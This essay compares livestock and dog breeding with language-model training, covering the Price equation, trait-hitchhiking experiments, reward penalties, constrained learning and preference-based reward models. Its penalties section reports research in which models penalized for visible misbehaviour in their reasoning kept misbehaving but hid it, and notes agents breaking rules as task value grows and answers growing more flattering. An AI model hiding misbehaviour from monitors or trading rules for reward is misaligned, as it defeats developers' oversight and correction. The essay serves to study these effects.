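|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 3.8% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| One | 58.8% | 4.1% | 0.27% | 0.09% |
| Two | Too few studies | 5.2% | 9.2% | 2.29% |

One copy adds about one percentage point of lean meat, and fewer than three in a thousand pigs with one copy die before slaughter. A breeder who chose the leanest animals would therefore tend to choose pigs with one copy and see little harm in them. But when two pigs with one copy each mate, a quarter of their piglets on average inherit two copies.

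The harm also grows faster than the variant spreads. Suppose pigs mate at random and the variant makes up 10% of all copies of the gene in a herd. Then 18% of the pigs have one copy and 1% have two. If the variant makes up 50%, then 50% of the pigs have one copy and 25% have two. At the Canadian death rates, 0.18% of pigs would die before slaughter in the first herd and 2.4% in the second. A breeder who recorded deaths until the variant reached 10% and extended the trend in a straight line would expect only 0.7% to die when it reached 50%. The correlated-response formula can fail in the same way, because it works best when many genes each have a small effect.

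Researchers used linkage in their search for the gene that causes the halothane reaction. *Malignant hyperthermia in Sus scrofa (pig)*, an entry in OMIA, a database of inherited animal traits, reports that Andresen and Jensen showed in 1977 that the reaction was linked to the gene for the enzyme PHI. The two genes are close together, so anyone selecting pigs for a particular form of the enzyme could have accidentally changed the pigs' reaction to stress.

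Linkage could also, in principle, explain the leanness. If all five breeds inherited the mutation from one source, they may have inherited a neighbouring gene for lean meat with it. Pigs with the variant have thicker muscle fibres, which fits a direct effect of the altered channel but does not rule out linkage. Most of the literature treats leanness as an effect of *RYR1* itself.

Breeders responded as if the cause were pleiotropy. They used a DNA test to remove the variant and looked for leanness in other genes. *Sexual Dimorphism of Metabolite Profiles in Pigs Depends on the Genetic Background* reports that Bavarian Landrace and Large White herds are now free of the stress reaction, and that fewer than 1% of Piétrain pigs have two copies. In Murray and Johnson's survey, 53% of the dead or dying pigs had at least one copy. By 2006 the share was about 5% among dead pigs and those unable to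 walk, according to *A defect in dystrophin causes a novel porcine stress syndrome*. The two groups differ slightly, but not enough to explain so large a fall. Some pigs with normal *RYR1* still react badly to halothane, so the test did not remove every cause of stress reactions.

*Balancing selection at a premature stop mutation in the myostatin gene* traces a form of leg weakness in pigs to two copies of a mutation in a gene that restrains muscle growth. As with *RYR1*, selection can keep a harmful variant common if animals with one copy do well on the traits breeders want.

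### The Price equation

A language model has no heritability or genetic correlation to estimate, but the Price equation can still describe how its traits change.

Let p be a member's share of the population and s the amount of some trait it has. For a language model, a member is a question paired with a possible answer, and p is the probability of that pair. The average level of the trait, T, is the sum of p × s over all members. An update changes each share from p to p′, and ω is the ratio p′/p. A member that becomes 20% more common has an ω of 1.2. Since the new shares add up to 1, the average of ω over the old population is also 1.

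Suppose first that no member's own trait changes. The new average of the trait is the sum of p′ × s, which equals the sum of p × ω × s. In other words, it is the old population's average of ω × s, or E[ωs], where E means an average weighted by the old shares. The old average of the trait was E[s]. Because E[ω] is 1, the change can be written as:

ΔT = E[ωs] − E[ω]E[s] = Cov(ω, s)

The right-hand side is the definition of a covariance. A trait rises if members with more of it tend to become more common, whatever the reason.

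For example, suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, each with a probability of 25%, and only the first and third contain a list, so half of its answers contain lists. Training changes the probabilities to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so the values of ω are 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4. The average of ω × s is (1.6 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.6, a rise of 0.1 from the original 0.5. Adding the new probabilities of the two answers with lists gives the same result, 40% + 20% = 60%.

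If members can also change, each by an amount Δs, the equation needs a second term:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]

The covariance is the selection term, and the term added to it is the transmission term. Training can't change whether an already written answer contains a list, so the transmission term there is zero. In animals, the transmission term covers any average difference between parents and their offspring, such as one caused by a mutation or worse feed.

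The correlated-response formula is a special case of the general equation. In the invented herd, s is an animal's genetic value for fertility and ω is its number of offspring relative to the average. If the breeder selects only on yield, and genetic values for fertility change linearly with yield, the covariance of s and ω equals i × h₁ × h₂ × r × σ₂. A breeder can estimate all of these quantities before choosing any parents, whereas nobody knows ω in the general equation until the change has happened.

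### Trait hitchhiking in language models

Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation in a simulation small enough to calculate everything exactly. It had 512 questions with 16 possible answers each. Each answer had a hidden quality that set its chance of earning a reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect the reward. They varied how strongly the trait correlated with quality, then trained for 2,000 updates.

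The trait became more common when good answers tended to have it and rarer when they tended to lack it. The reward rose the same way in every version. If no answer had the trait at the start, training could not produce it. The equation matched the results exactly because it is true by definition.

A real language model has too many possible answers to count, so its covariance has to be estimated from a sample. For each sampled answer, the researchers calculated its probability before and after an update and took the ratio as ω. They used this method on the arithmetic models they had trained with suggestions.

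The researchers tested how much a model relied on suggestions by giving it 512 questions in two versions, each with a different wrong suggestion. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the suggestion named that answer than when it named the other one. This difference is 0 for a model that ignores suggestions and 1 for a model that always copies them. The sum of the estimated covariances over 100 updates matched the total change in this measure to within 0.033, regardless of how often the training suggestions had been right.

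The third experiment followed traits inside a model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. Soubki and colleagues chose 15 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features to follow while they trained a model on school mathematics problems. Before training, five of these features were the most active in correct answers, five were the most active in wrong ones, and five had almost no relation to correctness.

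During training, features associated with correct answers generally became more active, and those associated with wrong answers became less active. The estimated changes correlated at 0.98 with the changes the researchers measured in separate samples. The slope of the line relating them was 1.02, so the estimates were about the right size as well as in the right direction.

For this test they had trained only the later layers of the model, so the part where they measured the features did not change and the transmission term stayed at zero. When they trained every layer, a feature could respond differently to the same text after an update. The transmission term was then about 2% of the average change for features associated with wrong answers and 55% for features associated with correct ones.

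In one case the two terms had opposite signs. Training made answers that activated a certain feature more common, but it also weakened the feature's response to those answers. The second effect was larger, so the feature's average activation fell in all three runs. Someone who tracked only that average would have wrongly concluded that training had selected against answers with the feature.

### How far ahead the formulas can reach

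Since the equation is true by definition, the experiment tested whether 512 sampled answers per update are enough to estimate the covariance. The correlation of 0.98 therefore does not measure forecasting accuracy. The method also needs the updated model, in which anyone could measure the trait directly. Its use is to separate selection from transmission after a trait has changed.

In the experiment, the correlation between each feature and correct answers before training generally predicted the direction of the feature's change but not its size. The features stopped changing after about three to five updates, while the model's accuracy kept improving, so extending the first few updates in a straight line would have greatly overstated the features' final change. Soubki and colleagues point out that a real forecast would need a further assumption about how the covariance changes. Breeders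 make such an assumption when they treat heritabilities and genetic correlations as constant.

That assumption is reasonable for a few generations but gets worse with time, because selection changes the frequencies of the variants that produce the correlation. Suppose a breeder selects for both yield and fertility. Variants that improve both traits spread until every animal has them, and then they no longer contribute to differences between animals. Variants that improve one trait but harm the other spread more slowly and contribute to those differences for longer, so the genetic correlation tends to become more negative. The 20-generation figure for the invented herd is therefore a warning about where selection is heading, and a breeder should re-estimate the parameters every few generations.

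The evidence from language models is also limited because the models were small and training was short. The arithmetic test used a model with about 0.5 billion parameters and the mathematics test used one with about 2 billion, far fewer than leading commercial models have. Soubki and colleagues suggest that trait hitchhiking could contribute to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly more widely, but they did not test this.

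Both the breeder's formula and the Price equation also require somebody to name the trait and find a way to score it. OpenAI could not have measured how often its models mentioned goblins until someone thought to count the mentions. Developers can partly compensate by saving copies of the model throughout training. Soubki and colleagues saved a copy after every update of their arithmetic models and made all their measurements afterwards. A company that did the same could score a newly discovered trait in the old copies and find out when it began to spread.

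## Weighting several traits in one objective

A breeder who expects fertility to fall can add it to the criterion, but must decide how much it should count against yield. Iowa State University's *Multiple Trait Selection* (2021), a set of teaching materials for plant breeders, lists several ways to select on more than one trait. In tandem selection, the breeder improves one trait to the desired level before moving on to the next. This works badly when the traits have a negative genetic correlation, because selecting on the second undoes part of the gain in the first. With independent culling levels, the breeder sets a minimum for each trait and discards every individual that falls below any minimum. This can reject a cow with record yield and slightly too little fertility while keeping one that barely passes on both. A selection index combines the traits into one weighted score, so a large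 strength can make up for a small weakness.

### The Smith–Hazel index

The plant breeder H. Fairfield Smith worked out in 1936 how to choose the weights in such a score, and Lanoy Hazel applied the method to animals in 1943. The breeder first writes the goal as a sum:

H = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + …

Each g is an animal's genetic value for one trait, and each a is that trait's economic weight, the value of one more unit of the trait when the others stay the same. Nobody can observe genetic values directly, so the breeder ranks animals by an index of their measurements, x:

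I = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Progress towards the goal is proportional to the correlation between I and H, and these index weights make the correlation as high as possible:

b = P⁻¹Ga

Here a is the list of economic weights and b is the list of index weights. G is the table of genetic variances and covariances from Lande's equation. P is the corresponding table for the measurements, and multiplying by its inverse, P⁻¹, is the matrix version of dividing by P.

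The covariance of I and H is b′Ga, and the variance of I is b′Pb, where b′ is b written as a row. The correlation between I and H is highest when Pb is proportional to Ga, which gives the formula. Ga measures how much each measurement covaries with H, both through the trait's own genes and through genetically correlated traits. Multiplying by P⁻¹ then reduces the weight of measurements that vary mostly for non-genetic reasons, and divides the weight between measurements that largely repeat each other.

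In the invented herd, yield has a heritability of 0.3, fertility has one of 0.05, and their genetic covariance is −0.037. Suppose that the measured traits are uncorrelated and that the breeder expresses each in its own standard deviations. P then has no effect, and b is simply Ga. If the breeder values a standard deviation of fertility as much as one of yield, both economic weights are 1, and the index weights are:

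- yield: 0.3 − 0.037 = 0.263
- fertility: −0.037 + 0.05 = 0.013

Equal economic weights produce an index in which a yield record counts about 20 times as much as a fertility record, because a fertility record reveals little about a cow's genes and the genes that improve fertility tend to lower yield.

The expected response is i × Gb / √(b′Pb). At the same selection intensity as before, 1.4, yield rises by 0.417 standard deviations a generation and fertility falls by 0.048. Selecting on yield alone made fertility fall by 0.051, so valuing the two traits equally prevents only about 7% of the loss. This result is correct for equal weights, because a breeder who really values the traits equally should accept that exchange. If the breeder is unhappy with it, the weights need to change.

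A negative weight on a trait does not guarantee that the trait will decline. In 1981, Kashyap and colleagues reported that their poultry index gave flightiness a negative weight, yet the birds became flightier. The weight may have been too small to overcome the effect of selecting on the other traits, as in the invented herd, or the estimates behind it may have been wrong. An index based on individual records can also fail when animals kept together affect one another's behaviour.

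### Setting the change instead of the weight

Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog introduced the restricted index in 1959. The breeder names a trait that must not change, then chooses the index weights that give the most progress under that condition. In the herd, the expected change in fertility is zero when −0.037 × b₁ + 0.05 × b₂ = 0, where b₁ is the index weight on yield and b₂ is the weight on fertility. With b₂ at about 0.73 times b₁, yield rises by 0.308 standard deviations a generation, about 27% less than under selection on yield alone.

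An ordinary index would give the same ranking if the economic weight on fertility were 3.3 times that on yield, so the restriction implies this weight even though no one stated it. If the two traits were worth the same, holding fertility constant would lose about 17% of the total value that an ordinary index with equal economic weights could have gained.

In a desired-gains index, which John Pesek and R. J. Baker proposed in 1969, the breeder chooses the relative gains and calculates the index weights that would produce them. If the breeder measures every trait in the list of desired gains, d, the weights are b = G⁻¹d, where G is the genetic covariance matrix. A breeder who wants one unit of improvement in fertility for every ten in yield would gain 0.022 standard deviations a generation in fertility and 0.223 in yield. Yield would improve only about half as fast as it would under selection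 for yield alone.

| Breeder's choice | Economic weight on fertility, if yield is 1 | Change in yield | Change in fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record fertility but give it no value | 0 | +0.423 | −0.060 |
| Select on yield alone | 0.7 (implied) | +0.420 | −0.051 |
| Value both equally | 1 | +0.417 | −0.048 |
| Hold fertility level | 3.3 (implied) | +0.308 | 0 |
| Ask for gains of ten to one | 4.3 (implied) | +0.223 | +0.022 |

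The top row calls for caution because recording fertility but giving it no economic weight makes fertility fall faster than if nobody had recorded it. The formula then uses poor fertility as a sign of good genes for yield.

All of these calculations depend on the estimated genetic correlation. If the true correlation in the herd were −0.5 instead of −0.3, the index meant to keep fertility constant would lower it by 0.028 standard deviations per generation. So a breeder who restricts a trait still has to measure it in each generation.

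### How selection for milk affected fertility

Dairy cattle breeders have made several of these choices in turn. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) reviews the indexes that the United States Department of Agriculture (USDA) has published since 1971, when the index included only milk and fat. *The impact of genetic selection for increased milk yield* (Oltenacu and Broom, 2010) reports that average milk production per American cow rose by 5,997 kilograms between 1957 and 2007, and attributes 56% of the rise to genetics.

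Fertility declined over much of the same period. In Britain, the share of cows that became pregnant at the first insemination fell from 56% in 1975–1982 to about 40% in 1995–1998. In 143 American herds, inseminations per conception rose from 2.0 to more than 3.5 between 1980 and 2000, and the average interval between calvings grew from under 13 months to more than 14.5.

Oltenacu and Broom conclude that fertility and health declined largely because of selection for milk. The American figures suggest a smaller genetic share of the fertility decline, at least in the 1990s. VanRaden measures fertility by daughter pregnancy rate, which USDA calculates from the number of days a cow takes to become pregnant after calving. The genetic value of American Holsteins for this trait fell by 1.0 percentage point between 1990 and 2000, equivalent to about four more days, whereas the interval between calvings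 in the 143 herds grew by more than 20 days a decade. The herds and years differ, so the comparison is rough, but feeding, housing and heat detection probably mattered too.

Sweden's national index already included 12 traits in 1975, and VanRaden found that only Scandinavian national indexes included health traits before 1994. Norwegian breeders selected for resistance to mastitis, an udder infection. The number of cows treated for it each year rose from 15 per 100 in 1975 to 44 in 1994, then fell to 23 in 2002. Oltenacu and Broom attribute the fall to selection. But a fall of almost half in eight years is fast for an animal that takes two years to have its first calf, so farmers may also have improved their hygiene or treated fewer mild cases.

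In 1994, USDA added productive life, a measure of how long a cow stays in the herd, to its index, which has been called Net Merit since then. It added daughter pregnancy rate in 2003. *Changes to Evaluation System* (VanRaden, Seykora and colleagues, 2003) reports that the emphasis for the new traits of 2003 was taken mainly from milk volume and productive life. USDA (2025) published the latest revision. The table shows each trait's percentage of the total emphasis, with a negative figure where breeders should select against the trait. The figures up to 2003 are from VanRaden. USDA has since changed how it calculates them, so the last column is not exactly comparable.

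| Trait | 1971 | 1984 | 1994 | 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk volume | 52 | −2 | 6 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Fat | 48 | 45 | 25 | 22 | 31.8 |
| Protein | – | 53 | 43 | 33 | 13 |
| Productive life | – | – | 20 | 11 | 13 |
| Daughter pregnancy rate | – | – | – | 7 | 2.1 |
| All others, ignoring sign | – | – | 6 | 27 | 36.9 |

VanRaden expected the 2003 index to raise daughter pregnancy rate by 1.0 point a decade, reversing the loss of the 1990s. Some of that change did not require a weight on fertility. The 2000 index had zero correlation with daughter pregnancy rate, so selecting on it should already have held fertility roughly level. One likely reason is that the index included productive life, which is shorter for cows that fail to conceive because farmers tend to sell them. But an index only affects herds whose owners use it, and VanRaden notes that many breeders were slow to adopt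 or emphasize the new traits.

### A partial recovery

The genetic recovery depends on how fertility is measured. American breeders use predicted transmitting ability, which is half of an animal's estimated genetic value because a parent passes on half its genes. University of Wisconsin Extension gives estimates of how much the Holstein average for this measure changed between cows born in 2015 and cows born in 2020. Conception rate, the percentage of inseminations that succeed, rose by 0.5 points for cows and 1 point for heifers, but daughter pregnancy rate fell by 0.2 points. Productive life rose by 2.5 months, and milk rose by 750 pounds.

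Doubling that to get genetic values gives a loss of 0.4 points of daughter pregnancy rate in five years, not much slower than in the 1990s. Part of the loss may come from how the trait is measured. A farmer who deliberately waits longer before inseminating a cow makes her appear less fertile, and USDA acknowledges that some differences in daughter pregnancy rate may now reflect such decisions. It therefore moved a little of that trait's value to conception rate in the 2025 revision.

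That revision also reduced the weight on daughter pregnancy rate by 2.0 percentage points, according to *The new 2025 NM$ index*, a page by Alta Genetics, which sells bull semen. USDA now values one point of the rate at $6 over a cow's lifetime, compared with $17 in 2003. Conception rates and age at first calving now have separate weights, and the four fertility measures together make up 5.4% of the emphasis.

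If breeders select on the 2025 index, USDA expects genetic values to rise over a decade by 1,537 pounds for milk, 7.7 months for productive life and more than 2 points for each conception rate. It expects daughter pregnancy rate to fall by 0.2 points, even though the index gives that trait a positive weight. A positive weight can slow a trait's decline without stopping it, as in the invented herd.

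### Separating the new weights from genomic selection and management

Genomic selection, based on DNA markers, spread through dairy breeding from about 2010. According to Groen Kennisnet, it makes balanced improvement of milk and fertility easier because it estimates genetic value more accurately, especially for young animals with no records of their own. It helps most with traits of low heritability.

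Whether better accuracy helps fertility, however, depends on the economic weights. Suppose a DNA test revealed every cow's exact genetic values in the invented herd, which no real test can do. Selection on yield alone would then lower fertility by 0.094 standard deviations a generation, almost twice as fast as without the test. With equal economic weights, fertility would rise by 0.035 instead of falling by 0.048, and yield would rise by 0.70. Genomic selection with the old weights would therefore have made the decline in fertility worse, but changing the weights may not have reversed it without genomic selection.

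Farmers can also raise pregnancy rates through management, without changing any genes, by detecting heat more reliably or using hormones to time insemination. National genetic evaluations remove most of the effect of management by comparing cows kept in the same herd at the same time, but counts of pregnancies or illnesses still include it. Norway's mastitis figures improved before genomic selection was introduced, so genomic selection can't explain the improvement, but the figures don't show how much came from selection and how much from better care.

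The effects of the new weights and genomic selection are hard to separate in the American figures because breeders used both on the same animals. A clean test would compare two similar groups of cattle with the same DNA testing and management, one selected on the old weights and one on the new.

### Penalties in machine training

Developers of language models face the same problem when they subtract a penalty for an unwanted trait from the reward:

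reward = R − λS

R is the score for the task, S is the amount of the trait, and λ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty. The Price equation shows how large λ must be. In the simplest case, training changes each answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward is above or below average. The change in the trait is then proportional to:

Cov(R − λS, S) = Cov(R, S) − λVar(S)

The trait falls only if the penalty λ is greater than Cov(R, S) / Var(S). For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this ratio is the difference in average task score between answers with the trait and answers without it. If flattering answers score 0.2 points higher, a penalty of 0.1 only slows the growth of flattery, while a penalty of 0.3 makes it decline.

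In the arithmetic task that Soubki and colleagues used, suppose a model guesses among the four options and earns one point for a correct answer. If the suggestions are right half the time, an answer that follows one is correct 50% of the time and any other answer about 17% of the time, so the penalty for following suggestions would have to exceed the difference of 0.33 points. If the suggestions are right 25% of the time, the difference is zero, and if they are right 10% of the time, following them lowers the expected score even without a penalty. The results of the experiment agree with this. The difference also changes as a model learns arithmetic, so a penalty that works early in training may later be too small or needlessly large.

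When a reward has several scored components, each component's influence depends on how much it varies as well as on its stated weight. In the 2025 Net Merit index, one point of daughter pregnancy rate is worth $6 and one pound of protein $3.33, but protein has six times the influence because bulls differ by many more pounds of protein than points of pregnancy rate.

In language models, a component's influence can vary from one question to the next. DeepSeek-AI's training method divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of the scores for all answers to the same question. Suppose a developer adds a language score to a correctness score before that step. If all 16 answers to an easy question are correct, only the language scores differ, and the division enlarges tiny differences between them. On a harder question, where half the answers are wrong, the same differences have little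 effect. Developers who want a stable balance need to check how much each component varies among answers to the same question.

### Constraints and prohibitions

Constrained reinforcement learning resembles the restricted index. The developer sets a limit on the average amount of the trait, and the training program adjusts λ to meet it. After each update, a common method changes the penalty as follows:

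new λ = λ + η × (average S − limit)

Here η (eta) is a small step size, and λ can't go below zero. The penalty rises while the trait exceeds the limit and falls when the trait is below it. In the invented herd, with the two traits valued equally, keeping fertility constant required an extra economic weight of 2.3 on fertility. This extra weight corresponds to λ.

A limit on the average rate of violations still permits individual violations. If the limit is one rule-breaking answer in a thousand, a model that gives a million answers can break the rule a thousand times. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares ways for an AI agent to choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. If the weights on the two are fixed, the probability of choosing the task approaches one as the task becomes more valuable, even in situations where people never reward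 that choice.

A fixed penalty will not reliably stop an agent from breaking a rule if the value of the task has no upper limit. Suppose the agent loses 10 points for breaking the rule and chooses according to a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. It breaks the rule 0.7% of the time when the task is worth 5 points and 99.3% of the time when the task is worth 15. To prevent this, a designer can cap the task reward or prohibit the action outright.

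A prohibition is safer when a single violation could end an agent's use. But Brennan and colleagues point out that a prohibition can't adapt if it is mistaken. They also model an agent that learns the balance from how often people reward each choice in each situation. With enough experience, this agent settles on the balance that people reward. Later training that rewards only the task can undo what the agent learned, although this takes longer if the agent has more experience and remembers that experience. Their evidence is mathematical proofs and experiments with small neural networks, and they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

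Penalties and constraints also act only on what the developer can detect. Brennan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized models for misbehaviour visible in their reasoning. When the training pressure was strong enough, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. A falling penalty score is therefore weak evidence that the trait has declined, unless the developer also checks the trait with a measure not used in training.

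### Who chooses the weights

The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB) publishes the American index. CDCB's *Introducing Net Merit 2025* (2025) describes how the latest weights were set. USDA scientists drafted them in the summer of 2024 from an economic model of a cow's lifetime income and costs, then changed some of the values after university experts commented. Two CDCB committees, one made up of producers, then reviewed the index, and the board approved it in December.

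CDCB also publishes indexes for farmers who sell milk for cheese, farmers who sell it for drinking, and farmers who graze their cows and need them to calve in season. The grazing index values a point of daughter pregnancy rate at $17.30, nearly three times its value in Net Merit, because a cow that conceives late misses the season.

VanRaden writes that committees often assign other weights by consensus, without a strict economic model. Of the 13 national Holstein indexes he compared, four favoured larger cows and three favoured smaller ones. Large cows win at shows and sell for more as beef, but they also eat more, and there is no reason to reward size again in an index that already counts milk.

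Even a careful economic model depends on price forecasts. The cows bred from today's selections will be giving milk years from now, and weighting traits by the prices at that time would take what the geneticist Jay Lush called "prophetic ability of a high order". USDA's 2021 index assumed $2.10 a pound for butterfat and $2.60 for protein, but over the next four years they averaged $2.88 and $2.27.

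Moderate errors like these have little effect on the overall ranking. For young Holstein bulls, the 2021 and 2025 indexes have a correlation of 0.992. A breeder who uses the wrong weights achieves a share of the possible progress equal to the correlation between the index used and the best one, so a correlation of 0.992 would mean losing less than 1% of that progress.

Individual traits can be much more sensitive to the choice of weights than total value is. Suppose fertility in the invented herd is really worth 3.3 times as much as yield, but the breeder weights them equally. The herd still makes about 83% of the possible progress in total value, but fertility falls in every generation, when the best index would have held it level. Anyone choosing weights should therefore look at the expected change in each trait as well as the total, and CDCB gives farmers similar advice.

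Weights can also be right for one party and wrong for another. Penn State Extension's *Can investment in genetics boost my dairy farm's profitability* reports a comparison of Net Merit with farm accounts, in which each extra dollar of Net Merit was associated with $0.87 more net farm income per cow per year, rather than the $0.37 the index implied. Farmers who buy better genetics may also manage their herds better, which could explain much of the difference. But the result at least suggests that Net Merit ranks cows in a way that suits their owners.

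USDA counts only direct effects on herd profit in the index, so a case of mastitis has a value of −$98, covering treatment, labour and lost milk. A cow's pain counts only as far as it costs the farmer money. Oltenacu and Broom want breeding organisations to weight health and fertility for the sake of welfare as well. This disagreement is about what the goal should include, so better price data can't settle it.

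Some people can recognize a good candidate more easily than they can say how much weight they give each trait. In *Retrospective index weights used in multiple trait selection*, a team of maize breeders chose lines from 17 populations by judgement, and researchers then calculated the team's intuitive weights from the traits of the chosen lines. Breeders can use this calculation to see which trade-offs they have been making, including any they would not have chosen deliberately.

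## Learning the objective from human judgement

The maize breeders who chose lines by eye were using weights, which researchers calculated afterwards. Some goals are harder to reduce to weights. Nobody has a formula for a handsome dog or a helpful answer, but most people think they can recognise one, so breeders and AI developers ask people to judge the candidates. Selection then favours whatever the judges prefer, including traits that have nothing to do with the goal.

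### Show judges and short-faced dogs

Pedigree dog breeding has relied on human judgement since the nineteenth century. A breed club describes its ideal dog in a written breed standard, show judges reward the dogs that fit it best, and winners often become popular sires. The Bulldog changed quickly under this system. *English Bulldogs in the UK* (O’Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2022) describes the original as an athletic dog bred for bull-baiting, which Britain banned in 1835. During the 1890s, a new standard and show-ring fashion gave the breed a shorter face, a heavier build and bowed forelegs. Critics at the time already complained about noisy breathing and short lives.

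*Impact of Facial Conformation on Canine Health* (Packer, Hendricks and colleagues, 2015) collected the wording of the standards for eight short-faced breeds. Under the American standard, a Bulldog's face should be "extremely short". Only the American standards for the Boston Terrier and the Shih Tzu include a figure for muzzle length, and in both it is a maximum. Because no standard gives a minimum figure, a judge choosing between two otherwise equal dogs has a reason to prefer the shorter muzzle, however short both muzzles are.

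Packer and colleagues studied how muzzle length relates to brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS). In dogs with BOAS, the facial bones have become shorter but the soft palate and tongue have not shrunk to match, so soft tissue blocks the airway. Affected dogs struggle to exercise, overheat easily and sometimes collapse or die. The researchers used a tape measure on 700 dogs of 97 breeds at a referral hospital and divided each dog's muzzle length by the length of its skull from the eyes to the back of the head.

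Seventy of the dogs had BOAS. It affected more than 80% of those with a ratio below 0.1 and none of those with a ratio of 0.5 or more. The researchers' statistical model put the risk at 95% for a Pug with a ratio of 0.03, the lowest in the sample, and 48% for a Pug with a ratio of 0.21. Because hospital patients are not typical dogs, the researchers repeated the study on 154 short-faced dogs, mostly from breeders, and found much the same relationship.

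Bulldogs also have health problems unrelated to breathing. O'Neill and colleagues compared the 2016 veterinary records of 2,662 English Bulldogs with those of 22,039 other dogs. Vets had diagnosed at least one disorder in 76% of the Bulldogs and 66% of the others, although the Bulldogs were younger. Inflammation in the folds of the skin affected 6.7% of Bulldogs and 0.2% of other dogs. Bulldogs had higher odds of 24 of the 43 disorders compared and lower odds of six, including gum disease. An earlier study, *Disorders of Bulldogs under primary veterinary care in the UK in 2013* (O'Neill, Skipper and colleagues, 2019), put the breed's median lifespan at 7.2 years.

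Only 4.2% of the Bulldogs had a recorded diagnosis of BOAS in 2016. This is almost certainly an underestimate, because vets who tested Bulldogs' breathing directly found several times as many cases. Packer and colleagues explain that owners often fail to report the signs because they regard snoring and laboured breathing as normal for the breed. Human judgement has this weakness more generally, because people compare a candidate with the others they have seen, and a fault that every candidate shares becomes hard to notice.

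### Is the muzzle to blame?

In *A cross-sectional study into the prevalence and conformational risk factors of BOAS*, Tomlinson, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude that treating a flat face as the primary cause of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS) is probably an oversimplification. They listened to the breathing of 898 dogs before and after exercise, from 14 breeds that did not include the Bulldog, French Bulldog or Pug. Muzzle ratio explained only about 16% of the variation in whether a dog had noisy breathing, and adding nostril width and body fat raised this to 20%. King Charles Spaniels have almost no muzzle, with an average ratio of 0.05, yet 40% of them breathed normally, compared with 11% of Pekingese. *Conformational risk factors of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome (BOAS)* reports that among the three most popular breeds, muzzle ratio was associated with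 the disorder in only one, and only weakly.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Almost all Pugs have a very short muzzle, so muzzle length can't explain much of why some Pugs breathe worse than others. It could still explain why Pugs breathe worse than Beagles, but breeds differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't prove that the muzzle is responsible.

In *A solution right under our nose?*, Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) compared 51 Pugs with 99 crosses between Pugs and either Beagles or Jack Russell Terriers. The crosses had longer muzzles, wider nostrils, and fewer breathing, eye and skin disorders. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the muzzle, because crossing changes many genes at once and owners volunteered their dogs. But both groups of owners described similar behaviour in their dogs and similar relationships with them, so the Pug's extreme face seems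 to add little to its value as a companion except its looks.

### Rewriting the standard or testing the dog

British breed standards for the Bulldog, French Bulldog and Pug changed substantially in 2009 to discourage exaggerated features. Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026), in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits*, argue that the wording of the standards has had little influence. The British standard for the French Bulldog has required "well-opened nostrils" since the early 1990s, but only 6% of the French Bulldogs with nostril grades in their data met that description.

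One reason is that most puppies no longer come from show lines. About 95% of recent French Bulldogs on the Royal Kennel Club's register had no parent or grandparent with a show-ring success, and 56% had a coat colour outside the breed standard. Puppy buyers are the effective judges of these dogs, and Youens and colleagues report that people choose such breeds mainly for their distinctive flat-faced look. The Royal Kennel Club helped produce the analysis and has an interest in playing down the effect of its standards. Show judges may also be part of the problem. Youens and colleagues cite a Swedish survey in which judges considered it essential to follow the standard even when health suffers, while owners, breeders and vets disagreed.

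The alternative is to measure breathing itself. In 2019 the Kennel Club and the University of Cambridge introduced a test in which an assessor listens to a dog before and after exercise and grades it from 0 to 3. Ilska and colleagues estimate the heritability of the grade at 0.21 in Bulldogs, 0.28 in Pugs and 0.45 in French Bulldogs, so selective breeding should improve it. Between 16 and 20% of the tested dogs in each breed had a grade of 2 or 3, which counts as clinical disease. The true share is probably higher, because testing is voluntary and owners of badly affected dogs have little reason to have them tested. In early 2025, both parents had been tested in 17.5% of Pug litters and 4.3% of French Bulldog litters. From 2026, dogs graded 2 or 3 can't enter Crufts, Britain's main dog show.

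In Finland, breeders test far more of their dogs, but the first version of the test was too easy. Lilja-Maula, Mäki and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland*, report that 94% of dogs passed its timed 1,000-metre walk. Yet 22 to 30% of the dogs in the three popular breeds had moderate or severe signs of BOAS. The researchers recommend judging exercise, breathing noise and nostrils together. Neither country has yet shown that testing has improved the breathing of a whole breed.

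### How a language model learns from comparisons

Chatbot developers also rely on human judges. They usually first train a model to imitate good answers. People then read two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A choice is easier to collect than a mark out of ten, because two people who agree about which answer is better may still use the scale differently.

The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score, r. The usual formula for turning two scores into a prediction comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

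P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the choice a person actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If the two answers have equal scores, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer's score is two points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it is two points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training makes a large correction. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding five points to every score would not change the loss.

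The last step is reinforcement learning, which works as it did for DeepSeek-AI, except that the scores come from the reward model instead of fixed rules. The reward model can score millions of answers without a person reading them.

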